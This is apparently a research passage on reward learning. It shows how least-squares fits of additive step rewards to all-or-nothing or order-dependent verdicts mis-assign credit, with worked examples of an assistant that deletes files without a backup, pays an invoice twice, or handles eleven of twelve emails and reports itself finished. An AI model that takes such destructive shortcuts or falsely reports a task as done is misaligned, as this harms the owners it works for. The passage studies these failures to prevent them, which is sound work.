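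More data would not help, although a theorem by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, might suggest otherwise. They study the same least-squares fit and assume that the episode's score is a sum of step rewards. For any new policy, the gap between its average fitted total and its true average score is then at most of order

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{N}},$$

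where $H$ is the number of steps, $N$ the number of episodes, $|\mathcal R|$ the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ the permitted chance of failure. $C$ measures how well the data cover the new policy's individual steps. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes a step and how often the data policy took it.

An assistant that always deletes and never backs up is reasonably well covered in this sense. The cautious policy deleted in 10% of episodes and skipped the backup in 10%, so $C$ is 10. The error settles at 0.81 as $N$ grows, whereas it would shrink towards zero if the verdict were a sum. The data cover every step and the data policy meets the theorem's conditions, so the failure comes entirely from the verdict not being a sum.

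### Which step gets the credit?

The owner needs both steps equally, but fitting to the cautious policy's data gives deleting nine times the credit of backing up. Under this policy, the assistant usually backs up but rarely deletes. Deleting therefore usually changes the verdict, because the backup is already in place, whereas backing up rarely does and gets a credit of only 0.1.

The same pattern holds with more steps. Let $P$ be the probability that the data policy completes all of them. The credit of step $i$ is the product of the other steps' probabilities, or $P/p_i$, so the less often the policy completes a step, the more credit that step gets. Suppose a task has ten steps, nine of which succeed 95% of the time and one only 10%. The unreliable step gets a credit of 0.63, and each reliable step gets 0.07.

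A step that usually fails gets little credit if the other required steps usually fail too. If two steps each succeed 10% of the time, each gets a credit of 0.1, and the fitted total for the finished job is only 0.19. The credits are low because completing one step rarely finishes the job, even though both steps are required.

These credits are accurate for small changes to the data policy. If the cautious assistant deletes in 20% of episodes instead of 10%, its average verdict rises from 0.09 to 0.18, exactly as the fitted reward predicts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) derives the same incentive for language models whose answers a judge checks against a list of criteria. If a group of criteria counts only when all of them hold, and they hold independently, the gain from meeting one of them more reliably is proportional to the chance that the rest hold. When all the others already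 hold, meeting the last unmet criterion earns the group's full weight.

Training rarely stops at small changes, though. Once the assistant always deletes, the verdict depends entirely on whether it makes a backup, so a backup should get a credit of 1, but the fitted reward still gives it 0.1. Suppose the trainer also subtracts 0.2 for the time a backup takes. The fitted reward is then 0.81 for deleting without a backup and 0.71 for deleting with one. The owner's verdict, after the same subtraction, is 0 without a backup and 0.8 with one.

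Some developers give rarely completed steps more weight on purpose. In *CompoWorld*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) train an agent on workflows that cross several simulated services. The agent's reward is a weighted share of the criteria it meets, and each criterion's weight is 1.01 minus the fraction of recent attempts at that task that met it. For two criteria with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the weights are 11% and 89% of the total, close to the credits in the backup example. An attempt that meets only the rarer criterion would receive a reward of 0.89. They recompute the weights for every new batch of attempts, so this reward would fall as the rarer criterion became common, whereas the credits in an additive fit stay the same until someone refits it.

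### Longer chains

Suppose a task has $n$ required steps and the data policy completes each one independently with probability $p$. A step changes the verdict only if the agent completes the other $n-1$, so every credit is $p^{n-1}$. The constant is $-(n-1)p^n$. For ten steps, this gives the following fitted totals.

| Steps completed | Verdict | Fitted total, $p=0.5$ | Fitted total, $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
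| 10 | 1 | 0.011 | 0.74 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.007 | −0.04 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.001 | −1.20 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.009 | −3.14 |

At $p=0.5$, the fit barely distinguishes a finished job from an unfinished one, and predicts about 0.01 for an episode the overseer scores 1. At $p=0.9$, it separates them better, but it gives an agent that does nothing a far lower score than one that completes nine steps and fails, even though the overseer gives both 0.

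The share of the variance in the verdict that the fit explains follows from the credits. For independent steps, Marichal and Mathonet show that it is the sum of the squared correlations between the verdict and each step. Here that sum is

$$\frac{n\,p^{2(n-1)}\,p(1-p)}{p^n(1-p^n)}=\frac{n\,p^{n-1}(1-p)}{1-p^n}.$$

For ten steps it is about 1% at $p=0.5$ and about 59% at $p=0.9$.

The right-hand side is also the probability that a failed episode is missing exactly one step. A sum can fit these failures if the deduction for one missing step is close to the value of the whole job. But it then subtracts the same amount again for each further missing step, while the verdict stays at 0. At $p=0.5$ a failed episode typically misses about five steps, so a sum fits very badly.

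One reason to give credit for partial progress is that strict verdicts provide little information. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for office work, gives both an average partial score and the strict pass rate on AutomationBench, because the pass rate alone hides most of the change in performance between saved versions of the model. The two scores can differ widely. On the same benchmark, the agent in *CompoWorld* earns 72.68% of the available partial credit but completes 32.33% of the tasks.

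Those partial scores come from a program that checks each requirement separately. An additive fit uses only the verdicts, so it lacks this early information. If no episode in the data succeeds, every verdict is 0 and so is every fitted reward. With ten steps at $p=0.5$, one episode in 1,024 succeeds and each credit is about 0.002. Distinguishing a credit that small from zero would take roughly 4,000 episodes, about four of them successful. The fit therefore offers little guidance early in learning, when a reward for partial progress would be most useful.

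### When certain failure beats likely success

Suppose a job has $n$ required steps and an agent can choose between two ways of doing it. The first always completes exactly $k$ steps, where $k < n$. The second is a gamble that completes all $n$ with probability $q$ and otherwise none. The first is worth 0 to the overseer and the gamble is worth $q$.

If every step has the same positive credit $r$ and the constant is $c$, the first way has a fitted total of $kr+c$ and the gamble averages $qnr+c$. The difference is

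$$r\,(k-qn),$$

so the fitted reward prefers certain failure whenever $q<k/n$.

In AutomationBench, Shepard and Salimans find that when a task involves a list, such as twelve emails, agents frequently handle some of the items and then report that they have finished. Suppose one agent always handles eleven of the twelve emails, and another processes all twelve in a single batch, which works 90% of the time and otherwise changes nothing. The fitted reward ranks the first agent higher, because 11/12 is about 0.917, which is more than 0.9. But the first agent never finishes the job, so choosing it over the second gives a regret of 0.9.

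The calculation assumes that the same step rewards, fitted before the options appeared, score both options. Refitting on episodes from the new options could change the credits. The calculation also assumes that the gamble completes no steps when it fails. The fitted reward compares the average number of completed steps, so a gamble that usually fails by missing one step would score much higher.

The threshold doesn't depend on how good the data policy was, since $r$ and $c$ both drop out. The threshold also stays the same if the log records skipped steps differently. If a skipped step leaves no entry, the fit has no constant, and each credit becomes $p^{n-1}/(1+(n-1)p)$. This removes the penalty for doing nothing, but with ten steps at $p=0.9$, completing nine still gives a reward of 0.38, nine-tenths of the 0.43 for completing all ten.

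When the credits are unequal, the threshold is the completed steps' share of the total credit. In the cautious assistant's case, deleting accounts for 90% of the credit, so the fitted reward is higher on average for always deleting without a backup than for a gamble that does the whole job 89% of the time and otherwise leaves the folder alone.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, describe a closely related fault in rewards that add up checklist scores. An answer can earn points for its use of evidence even though the facts it rests on are wrong. Each score may be reasonable, and the error comes from adding them without checking whether one depends on another. People choose the weights in their setting, but least squares produces the same fault when it fits weights to verdicts that contained no partial credit.

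Unfinished work often has some value. Eleven answered emails may well be better than none, and an overseer who gives them 0 may be using a crude scale. But the fitted step rewards contain no information about that value. They reflect how often the data policy completed the other steps, so fitting to the cautious assistant's data rewards the destructive half of the job and gives almost nothing for the harmless half. An overseer who thinks partial progress is worth something would do better to score it directly.

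### A perfect fit that is unsafe

So far the assistant has chosen its two steps independently, and the fit has always left some error. If a more sensible policy generates the data, the error can disappear and the reward can become more dangerous.

Suppose the assistant never deletes a folder without first backing it up. In half of the episodes it does neither, and the verdict is 0. In a quarter it makes a backup and stops, and the verdict is again 0. In the remaining quarter it does both, and the verdict is 1. A constant of 0, no credit for the backup and a credit of 1 for deleting reproduce all three verdicts exactly.

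This is the only exact solution. The episodes with neither step force the constant to be 0, those with only a backup then force the backup's credit to be 0, and so deleting must get a credit of 1. A later policy that deletes the folder without backing it up earns the full reward of 1, even though it destroys the owner's files. If backing up takes any effort, training on this reward favours that policy.

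The missing fourth episode is where the assumption of a sum does its damage. For an additive verdict, the exchange test would determine its value from the other three:

$$V(\text{skip},\text{delete})=V(\text{backup},\text{delete})+V(\text{skip},\text{leave})-V(\text{backup},\text{leave})=1+0-0=1 .$$

The regression fills the gap in the data by treating the verdict as a sum of step rewards. Its answer would be correct if the verdict were a sum, but it is wrong when every step is required. Testing the reward on new episodes from the same policy would not reveal the error, because the reward fits those episodes exactly.

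A few examples of the bad behaviour don't fix the fit. Suppose the assistant deletes without a backup in 1% of episodes and takes neither step in 49%. The overseer scores all the bad episodes 0, but their fitted reward falls only from 1 to 0.91. If they make up 10% of the data, replacing episodes with neither step, their fitted reward is still 0.49. Least squares balances the error on these episodes against errors on much more common ones.

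The problem resembles a well-known failure in the video game CoinRun, which *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes. The coin was always on the right during training, so agents could learn to run to the right rather than to get the coin. Both explanations fit the training data in CoinRun, but in the backup task a sum can't represent the correct explanation, that both steps are necessary, so the regression's only exact solution is wrong. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) warns more generally that learned rewards can seem very close to the true one and still fail badly when an agent optimises them.

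If the assistant always did both steps or neither, the split of credit would be arbitrary, as in the earlier example of a step that always copies another. Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, acknowledge this limitation in their method, which predicts a reward from a sum of contributions by earlier states. The method did credit the key in a two-step task where opening a door earns 5 points only if the agent has picked up a key. But it predicted the reward at each moment, and it multiplied the contributions of earlier states by a factor that depended on the current state, rather than fitting a plain sum over the episode. Picking up the key could therefore raise the predicted reward at the door and nowhere else.

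Whether a perfect fit is safe depends on why the data contain no episodes that skip a required step. In the household task, an agent cannot deliver a knife it has never picked up, so giving delivery the credit for picking it up does no harm. But an agent can deliver a dirty knife. If every agent in the data cleaned the knife before delivering it, the fit could give delivery all the credit, and a new agent could skip the cleaning and still get the full reward.

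## What goes wrong when the order of steps matters?

As the backup example showed, when the step description contains only the command, an additive reward gives the same total whether the backup comes before the deletion, as it should, or after it. The fitted reward may even give its highest total to an episode that leaves out one of the steps.

### Two actions in two slots

Suppose an episode has two steps, and the agent takes action A or action B at each. For instance, A could be backing up a folder and B deleting the original. The overseer gives a verdict of 1 to AB (A followed by B) and 0 to AA, BA and BB. The step description contains the action but not the step number or anything that happened earlier, so the step reward consists of two numbers, $r_A$ and $r_B$. AB and BA therefore have the same total, $r_A+r_B$.

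Let the data policy pick A with probability $p$ in each slot, independently, and write $q$ for $1-p$. The expected squared error is

$$p^2(2r_A)^2+pq\,(1-r_A-r_B)^2+pq\,(r_A+r_B)^2+q^2(2r_B)^2 .$$

The four terms belong to AA, AB, BA and BB. Setting the derivatives with respect to $r_A$ and $r_B$ to zero, and cancelling common factors, gives

$$4p\,r_A+2q\,(r_A+r_B)=q,\qquad 4q\,r_B+2p\,(r_A+r_B)=p .$$

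The solution is

$$r_A=\frac{(1-p)^2}{2},\qquad r_B=\frac{p^2}{2}.$$

As a check, substituting these values into the first equation gives $q(2pq+q^2+p^2)=q(p+q)^2$ on the left side, which equals $q$ because $p+q=1$. A separate constant would not improve the fit, because every episode has two slots and the two rewards can absorb it.

| Episode | Verdict | Fitted total, $p=0.2$ | Fitted total, $p=0.5$ | Fitted total, $p=0.8$ |
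|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| AB | 1 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| BA | 0 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| BB | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.64 |

At $p=0.5$ the fit predicts 0.25 for every episode, so it gives an agent no reason to prefer one over another. With a finite dataset, sampling noise would break the tie, and the agent would choose AA or BB more or less at random.

At $p=0.8$ the fitted rewards are 0.02 for A and 0.32 for B. BB therefore has the highest fitted total, 0.64, although it is worthless, and AB gets only 0.34. If A is a backup and B is a deletion, fitting to data from an assistant that mostly makes backups gives the highest total reward to deleting twice. At $p=0.2$ the two rewards swap, and AA has the highest total.

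No choice of data policy can fix this. The total for AB is halfway between the totals for AA and BB, so at least one of them scores as high as AB. In longer episodes of fixed length, the total depends only on how many times the agent chose B, so either all As or all Bs is among the highest-scoring sequences.

Data from a skilled policy doesn't help either. Suppose the policy produces AB in 90% of episodes, and AA and BB in 5% each. The two rewards are equal by symmetry, so the fit predicts the same value, 0.9, for all four episodes, including BA.

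Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study this kind of limit in general in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. A Markov reward depends only on the current situation, not on how the agent got there. They prove that some rankings of trajectories cannot be captured by any Markov reward. They also give polynomial-time algorithms that construct a suitable reward when one exists and report when none does. Least squares has no such check, so it returns two rewards here just as it would if the verdict really were a sum.

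### Why the rarer action gets the higher reward

The two slots call for opposite actions, but the step reward has to use the same numbers for both. Consider replacing A with B in the second slot. This gains a verdict of 1 whenever the first slot holds an A, which happens with probability $p$. Making the same replacement in the first slot loses a verdict of 1 whenever the second slot holds a B, which happens with probability $q$. The fit averages the two effects:

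$$r_B-r_A=\frac{p-q}{2}=p-\tfrac12 .$$

When the policy that generated the data mostly chooses A, an extra B is more likely to complete the sequence than to spoil it, so the fit assigns B the higher reward. The agent then learns to choose B in every slot, including the first, where it guarantees failure. Refitting on data from an agent that has shifted to B would give A the higher reward instead.

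The same effect is visible in the average verdict for each number of Bs. The average is 0 for episodes with no B, 0.5 for those with one B (AB and BA are equally common), and 0 again for those with two. The fit has to be a straight line, so it can't match this rise and fall. At $p=0.8$, episodes with no B make up 64% of the data, those with one B 32%, and those with two only 4%. The line therefore mostly follows the rise from no B to one, and it keeps rising to a value far above the actual average of 0 for BB episodes.

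In this example, the poor fit gives some warning. The fitted rewards explain 21% of the variance in the verdicts at $p=0.8$, none at $p=0.5$, and less than half at every value of $p$. But the warning disappears if the data policy always starts with A, just as it did when the assistant never deleted without a backup. Rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B then fit the data perfectly, but they give BB a total of 2, twice as much as AB, the only successful episode.

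### Adding a slot number

The simplest repair is to include the slot number in the step description, so that A in the first slot and A in the second can have different rewards. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the first slot holds A, and $x_2$ be 1 if the second holds B. The verdict is then $x_1x_2$, the same conjunction as in the backup example, and the fit is

$$\hat V=q\,x_1+p\,x_2-pq .$$

Both credits are positive as long as the data policy sometimes chooses each action, so AB gets the highest fitted score. At $p=0.8$, the score for AB rises from 0.34 to 0.84 and the score for BA falls from 0.34 to −0.16. The share of variance explained rises from 21% to 81%.

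The totals for AA and BB don't change. BB still gets 0.64, because a B in the second slot counts as partial progress. A policy that always fails can therefore still outscore one that usually succeeds, as happened with the twelve emails. Here, BB outscores any policy that produces AB less than 80% of the time and BA the rest of the time.

Sometimes a step reward only needs the step number as an extra input. In one of the navigation tasks that Early and colleagues built to test reward models with memory, a treasure gives the agent −1 point per step for the first 50 steps and +1 point per step afterwards. A reward that depends only on the agent's position can't represent this, but one that also depends on the step number can represent it exactly.

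In other tasks the agent's own earlier choices matter. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives "always go in the same direction" as an example of an instruction that no Markov reward can express. Always going left and always going right are both correct, but under a Markov reward any policy that mixes the actions of two optimal policies must also be optimal, including one that switches direction. Numbering the slots doesn't help, because either direction is correct in any slot if the agent has gone that way in every earlier one.

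In longer episodes, the slot number is also not enough for additive step rewards to fit the A-then-B task exactly. Suppose there are three slots, and the verdict is 1 if the agent does A and then B at any later point. The data policy again chooses A 80% of the time. Since its choices are independent, each slot's credit is the average verdict when the agent does one action there minus the average when it does the other. A gets a credit of 0.2 over B in the first slot, while B gets a credit over A of 0.6 in the second and 0.8 in the third. The constant is −0.12.

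| Episode | Verdict | Fitted total with slot numbers |
|---|---|---|
| ABB | 1 | 1.48 |
| BBB | 0 | 1.28 |
| AAB | 1 | 0.88 |
| ABA | 1 | 0.68 |
| BAB | 1 | 0.68 |
| BBA | 0 | 0.48 |
| AAA | 0 | 0.08 |
| BAA | 0 | −0.12 |

The fitted optimum, ABB, is a success, but BBB, which contains no A, ranks above three of the four successful episodes. If something prevents the agent from doing A in the first slot, it could still succeed with BAB, but the fitted reward is 0.6 higher for BBB. In the data, the first slot usually held an A, so a B in the second slot usually completed the sequence. The slot number doesn't indicate whether an A came first in the current episode.

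### Adding a memory of earlier steps

The step reward needs a flag that records whether A has already happened. In the two-slot example, the flag distinguishes B before any A from B after an A. A reward of 1 for B with the flag on, and 0 for every other step, reproduces all four verdicts, and these are the only rewards that do so exactly. The verdict on BB forces the reward for B with the flag off to be 0, BA then forces the same for A with the flag off, and AA and AB determine the other two rewards. The fitted rewards are therefore the same under any data policy that produces all four episodes, and they no longer depend on $p$.

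For longer episodes, one flag is enough if the episode ends at the first B after an A, or if the overseer gives a point for every such B. If the episode can continue and the overseer gives only one point, rewards based on the flag alone would total 2 for ABB. The step description must then also show whether the sequence is already complete. With both pieces of information, a reward of 1 for the first B after an A matches all eight verdicts in the table.

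*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) gives an everyday example with the same structure. A robot should earn a reward for bringing coffee only if somebody has asked for it and hasn't yet received it. If the state includes only the requests and deliveries happening at that moment, the reward depends on the past. Adding the still-open requests to the state removes that dependence.

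The idea of adding history to the state is much older than return decomposition. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (*Rewarding Behaviors*, 1996) observed that a history-dependent reward depends only on the current state if that state records enough history, but that designing such a state by hand is often difficult. Their algorithm builds it automatically from a description of the reward in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "once in the past" and "always in the past".

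A year later, in *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1997) described a version that adds variables to the existing state. The added variables must meet two requirements. First, together with the current state, they must determine whether the rewarded condition holds. Second, the program must be able to update each variable from the previous step's values alone. The flag for A meets both requirements, since it turns on when A happens and then stays on.

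The second condition can fail even when the first holds. Suppose B earns a reward only if the agent did A exactly two steps earlier. A variable for "A happened two steps ago" determines the reward, but updating it requires knowing whether A happened one step ago, so the state must include that too. A reward for answering a request within $k$ steps requires a longer record of the same kind.

A common modern form of this memory is the reward machine, a small diagram of stages in which events move the task from one stage to the next and each move can carry a reward. The A-then-B task has three stages: waiting for A, waiting for B, and finished. Only the move from the second stage to the third earns a reward. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) states that adding the state of a perfect reward machine to what the agent observes makes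 the task Markovian.

Both the reward function and the agent need this information. If the agent sees neither the slot number nor its own past, it must choose A with the same probability $x$ in both slots. It then succeeds with probability $x(1-x)$, which is at most 1/4 even when the step reward is correct.

### The key and the treasure

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists Early and colleagues among those who have dropped the usual assumption that an episode's value is the sum of its step rewards. Their key-and-treasure experiment closely resembles the A-then-B example. The state contains only the agent's position. Episodes last 100 steps, and each step in the treasure zone is worth 1 point if the agent has already visited the key zone and 0 if it hasn't.

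Early and colleagues collected 5,000 episodes from an agent moving at random and labelled each with its true total score. A random agent rarely finds the key and then the treasure, so they generated extra episodes and discarded surplus ones to balance the dataset. In half of the final dataset the agent reached the treasure after collecting the key, in a quarter it collected the key but never reached the treasure, and in a quarter it never collected the key.

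They then trained several neural networks to predict the total scores. The purely additive network assigned a reward to each position and summed the rewards. Their best overall design also summed step rewards, but it carried a memory of two numbers from step to step, so the reward for a position could depend on what had come before. The network had to learn what to store in that memory from the total scores alone.

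On episodes held back from training, the additive network had a mean squared error of 7.76 (standard error 0.23), and the network with memory had one of 0.39 (standard error 0.08), averaged over ten repeats. The typical error was therefore about 2.8 points for the additive network and 0.6 for the network with memory.

A simpler test by the same group isolates the cause. Each episode is a list of 10 to 20 numbers, and a number counts towards the total only while a switch is in the right position. The additive network's error was 0.03 when each step showed the switch's position, but 3.34 when each step showed only whether the switch flipped at that step. A network with memory had an error of 0.14 in the second version. The additive network therefore does well only when the step description contains the relevant history.

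These are errors in prediction. Early and colleagues didn't train an agent on the additive network's rewards, but the two-slot example suggests what such an agent would do. If the reward depends only on position, the agent does best by going to the position with the highest reward and staying there. It would fetch the key only if the key zone lay on the way or had a high enough reward to justify a detour, so it would probably fail in at least some episodes.

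Some agents trained on the rewards from the networks with memory and had access to that memory. The best of these performed almost as well as agents that received both the true reward and the true status of the key. Agents that received the true reward but saw only their position did poorly, as one would expect from the 1/4 ceiling.

Even the better reward model made a mistake. Early and colleagues tested it on an episode in which the agent enters the treasure zone without the key and stays there until the end, which is worth 0. After a while, the network's memory drifted into the region that normally means the agent has the key, and the network started giving rewards. The researchers suspect that the way they selected training episodes caused this. They had made sure that half of the episodes included the treasure with the key, but they hadn't reserved a share for long stays at the treasure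 without it, so a long stay in the training data was a good sign that the agent had the key.

### Order in later tests

Later work on non-additive scores doesn't always test order. In *Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards*, Tang, Cai and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier methods for assuming a plain sum and propose a model that takes the history into account. Their experiments use simulated movement tasks with three kinds of score. The first adds up the squares of the step rewards, keeping their signs. The second squares the total, keeping its sign, and the third gives extra weight to the largest step rewards. Shuffling the step rewards leaves all three scores unchanged. The sum of squares is also additive, since each step contributes an amount that depends on that step alone. The results therefore provide little evidence about tasks like A-then-B.

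A more powerful network can also miss the effect of order if its designers leave out the order of its inputs. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (Holmes and Chi, 2025) uses a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, as its reward model. It reads the whole episode before predicting the score. A transformer usually receives a code for the position of each input, but Holmes and Chi switched this code off in their experiments, where the scores were sums of ordinary step rewards. They advise switching it on when rewards depend on history, because otherwise the network receives the steps as "a jumbled and unordered mess".

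Some scores for language models also ignore order. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) describes a benchmark that compares a model's written reasoning about images with a list of reference steps. Its basic score counts matching steps wherever they appear. None of the highest-scoring models had more than 60% of its matched steps in the correct relative order. The benchmark therefore has a second score that combines coverage with order. Measuring order alone would be misleading, because a small model that matches only two or three steps can easily get them in sequence.

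*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) presents the most systematic test of history-dependent goals. Each task is a hidden machine with a few states. The agent and the environment take turns at random choosing symbols, every symbol moves the machine, and the agent earns 1 if the machine finishes in an accepted state. The agent sees the symbols but not the state. Allchin trains the agent directly on the final verdict, without fitted step rewards, so the experiment tests whether the agent builds the memory the task requires.

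In one task, the agent had to obtain a credential and later submit it, and it learned to do this even when the two events were far apart. Tasks that required a running count were much harder. When the symbols formed a binary number that had to be divisible by 11, the agent reached only 46% of the best achievable success rate.

Allchin traces much of the difficulty to whether any symbol can merge two different states, leading from both to the same state. The symbol A does this in the flag for A, because after an A it no longer matters whether there was an earlier one. In a counter, every past symbol continues to matter. Of 153 new machines, 103 had no symbol that merges states, and the agent failed to learn the hidden state in 86 of them. It failed in 20 of the other 50. Allchin also extracted machines from seven logs of real processes, including loan applications, purchasing and hospital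 care. All seven had symbols that merge states, and the agent could learn them, but they were simplified versions of the full workflows.

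## When does the distorted reward change which policy is best?

A fitted reward can give badly wrong credit and still lead an agent to the best policy. In the ten-step job where the data policy completes each step half the time, a finished job has a verdict of 1 but a fitted total of 0.011. Every other episode has a lower fitted total, so an agent that maximises the fitted reward still finishes the job.

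Errors at single steps also don't change which policy is best if they cancel over each episode, because a policy's average reward depends only on episode totals. *RUDDER* (2018), a paper on return decomposition, uses this to justify a correction that changes the rewards at individual steps but adds up to zero over the sequence. The expected return of each sequence stays the same, and so do the optimal policies. An additive fit changes which policy is best only when the errors in its totals differ between policies by enough to reverse their order.

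### When doing everything stays best

Suppose that doing a step never lowers the verdict, whatever else the agent has done, and that the data policy decides on each step independently, sometimes doing it and sometimes not. Suppose also that steps carry no penalty and that the agent can always do all of them. Then doing every step gives both the highest fitted total and the highest verdict.

When steps are independent, a step's credit is the average change in the verdict from completing it. If none of those changes is negative, their average isn't either, a property that Marichal and Mathonet prove for the weighted Banzhaf index. The fitted total is a constant plus the credits of the completed steps, so completing every step gives the highest total. It also gives the highest verdict, because adding a missing step never lowers the verdict.

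A credit of exactly zero can't mislead the agent either. The data policy produces every combination of the other steps with positive probability, so the average change is zero only if the step never changes the verdict. The regret from skipping it is then zero.

This result covers conjunctive verdicts and the three-copies example, but it assumes unlimited data. With a few hundred episodes, noise can easily turn a credit of 0.002 negative.

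Even when the fitted reward has the right optimum, training may be slow to find it. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse policy-gradient training of a simple model that chooses one output from a list. In the basic case, the score that sets an output's probability grows in proportion to both the output's current probability and the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. A common, mediocre output can therefore gain probability at the expense of a rare, excellent one, and they prove that the delay in reaching the best output can be arbitrarily long. In their illustration, the best output has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1. Training first settles on the mediocre output. When they cut its reward to −1, training moved directly to the best one, even though the new reward was less accurate. An additive fit to a conjunctive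 verdict tends to make the opposite error, because it rewards nearly finished episodes that the overseer scores 0.

### When steps have a cost

Suppose each step takes time or computing worth 0.3 to the owner, and the trainer knows this amount and subtracts it exactly. The rest of the reward is fitted to the cautious policy's data, in which the assistant backs up in 90% of episodes and deletes in 10%.

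| Episode | Verdict minus costs | Fitted total minus costs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither step | 0 | −0.09 |
| Backup only | −0.3 | −0.29 |
| Delete only | −0.3 | 0.51 |
| Both steps | 0.4 | 0.31 |

The fitted reward is highest for deleting without a backup, which is worth −0.3 to the owner. Doing both steps is worth 0.4, so the regret is 0.7.

The agent does a step only if its credit exceeds the penalty for doing it. Any positive credit is enough when there is no penalty, but the size of the credit matters when there is one. The backup's credit is only 0.1. Under the true reward, doing both steps is best when the penalty for each is below 0.5, and doing neither is best above that. The fitted reward leads to the best policy only if the penalty is below 0.1 or above 0.9.

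In long jobs, a much smaller penalty per step can change which policy is best. If a job has ten required steps and the data policy completes each step half the time, the fitted credit for each step is about 0.002. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, doing nothing is then the best policy under the fitted reward, although the finished job would be worth 0.9 after penalties.

### When the agent can't do every step

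A limit on the number of steps has a similar effect, because the agent must choose which to take. Suppose an assistant can send a client a report by exporting and emailing it or by printing and posting it, and the verdict is 1 if it completes either route. The data policy takes each step independently, with probability 0.9 for exporting and for printing, and 0.1 for emailing and for posting. Emailing changes the verdict only if the assistant has exported the report and hasn't completed the postal route, so its credit is 0.9 × (1 − 0.09), or about 0.82. Posting gets the same credit, while exporting and printing get about 0.09 each.

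If the assistant has time for all four steps, doing them all is still best. If it has time for only two, the best choice under the fitted reward is to email and post without exporting or printing anything. That earns a verdict of 0, whereas either complete route would have earned 1. The earlier choice between answering eleven emails for certain and gambling on all twelve also breaks this condition, because neither option guarantees every step.

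Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, studied the same kind of choice for training data. A common practice is to assign each example a credit and keep the $k$ examples with the highest credits. They prove that, without assumptions about how examples combine, comparing two datasets by Shapley values alone can be no better than guessing.

They explain the problem with three clients who can each supply data. In the first case, each client has a different third of what a model needs. In the second, clients 1 and 2 both have the same two-thirds, and client 3 has the rest. Every client's Shapley value is 1/3 in both cases. But clients 1 and 3 together are worth 2/3 in the first case and 1 in the second, while clients 1 and 2 together are worth 2/3 in both. The Shapley values therefore don't show whether one pair is better than the other.

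However, the same paper proves that choosing by Shapley value is optimal for every $k$ if the value of a set is an increasing function of a sum of weights. A conjunctive verdict has this form, since it is 1 when the number of completed steps reaches $n$. But the proof treats all examples symmetrically, so it carries over to an additive fit only if the data policy performs every step equally often. In the paper's experiments with clean data, choosing by Shapley value did about as well as choosing at random. When many examples had wrong labels, it roughly matched or beat the best of 50,000 random subsets.

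Diminishing returns also limit the loss. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) cites a guarantee by Chi and colleagues (2025) for cases where each item adds less value as the set grows. The chosen set is worth at least $(1-c)^2$ times the best set of the same size, where $c$ measures how much of an item's value can disappear when the other items are present. If at most half can disappear, the chosen set is worth at least a quarter as much as the best one. The guarantee doesn't cover required steps, because each is worth more when the others are done.

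### When the data policy's steps go together

If the data policy doesn't choose its steps independently, a helpful step can get a negative credit. Suppose the owner gives an episode 0.8 if the assistant both backs up the folder and deletes the original, and adds 0.2 if it writes a report of what it did. None of these steps ever lowers the verdict. The assistant decides on the backup and the deletion with separate coin flips. It writes a report in 90% of the episodes where it did exactly one of them, and in 10% of the other episodes.

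Writing a report has no correlation with backing up or with deleting, so its credit is simply the difference between two averages. The assistant did both main steps in 5% of the episodes with a report and in 45% of those without one. The credit is therefore

$$0.2+0.8\,(0.05-0.45)=-0.12 .$$

The backup and the deletion each get a credit of 0.4. The fit penalises reporting because the assistant mostly wrote reports when a job was half finished. The policy that maximises the fitted reward therefore makes the backup, does the deletion and skips the report, which gives a regret of 0.2.

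### When doing more can hurt

The invoice example breaks the condition that an extra step never lowers the verdict, because the owner wants exactly one payment. If the data policy makes each payment 20% of the time, independently, each payment gets a credit of 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. The average verdict is 0.32, so the constant is 0.08. The fitted total is 0.08 for no payment, 0.68 for one and 1.28 for two. An agent that maximises this reward therefore pays twice, and its regret is 1.

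Only 4% of the episodes in the data contain both payments, so they have little influence on the fit. In most of the data, making one payment is better than making none, and the fit credits a second payment with the same gain. If the data policy makes each payment 80% of the time, both credits are −0.6 and the fitted optimum is to pay nothing, which is also worth 0. The fit selects a single payment, which is the right answer, only if the data policy already makes that payment more than half the time and the other less than half the time.

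The A-then-B task showed the same kind of failure when BB had the highest fitted total.

### How large can the regret be?

The prediction error limits the damage. Write $V(\pi)$ for the average verdict of policy $\pi$ and $\hat V(\pi)$ for its average fitted total. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy and $\hat\pi$ the one that maximises the fitted reward. Adding and subtracting the fitted totals gives

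$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)=\big[V(\pi^*)-\hat V(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat V(\pi^*)-\hat V(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat V(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The middle bracket is at most zero, because no policy has a higher fitted total than $\hat\pi$. If the prediction is within $e$ of the verdict on every episode the agent could produce, each of the other two brackets is at most $e$. So the regret is at most $2e$. Known costs don't affect this bound, since they are the same in the true and fitted values and cancel.

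So if the best policy beats every alternative by more than $2e$, it also ranks first under the fitted reward. Otherwise a different policy may rank first, but it will be at most $2e$ worse than the best one.

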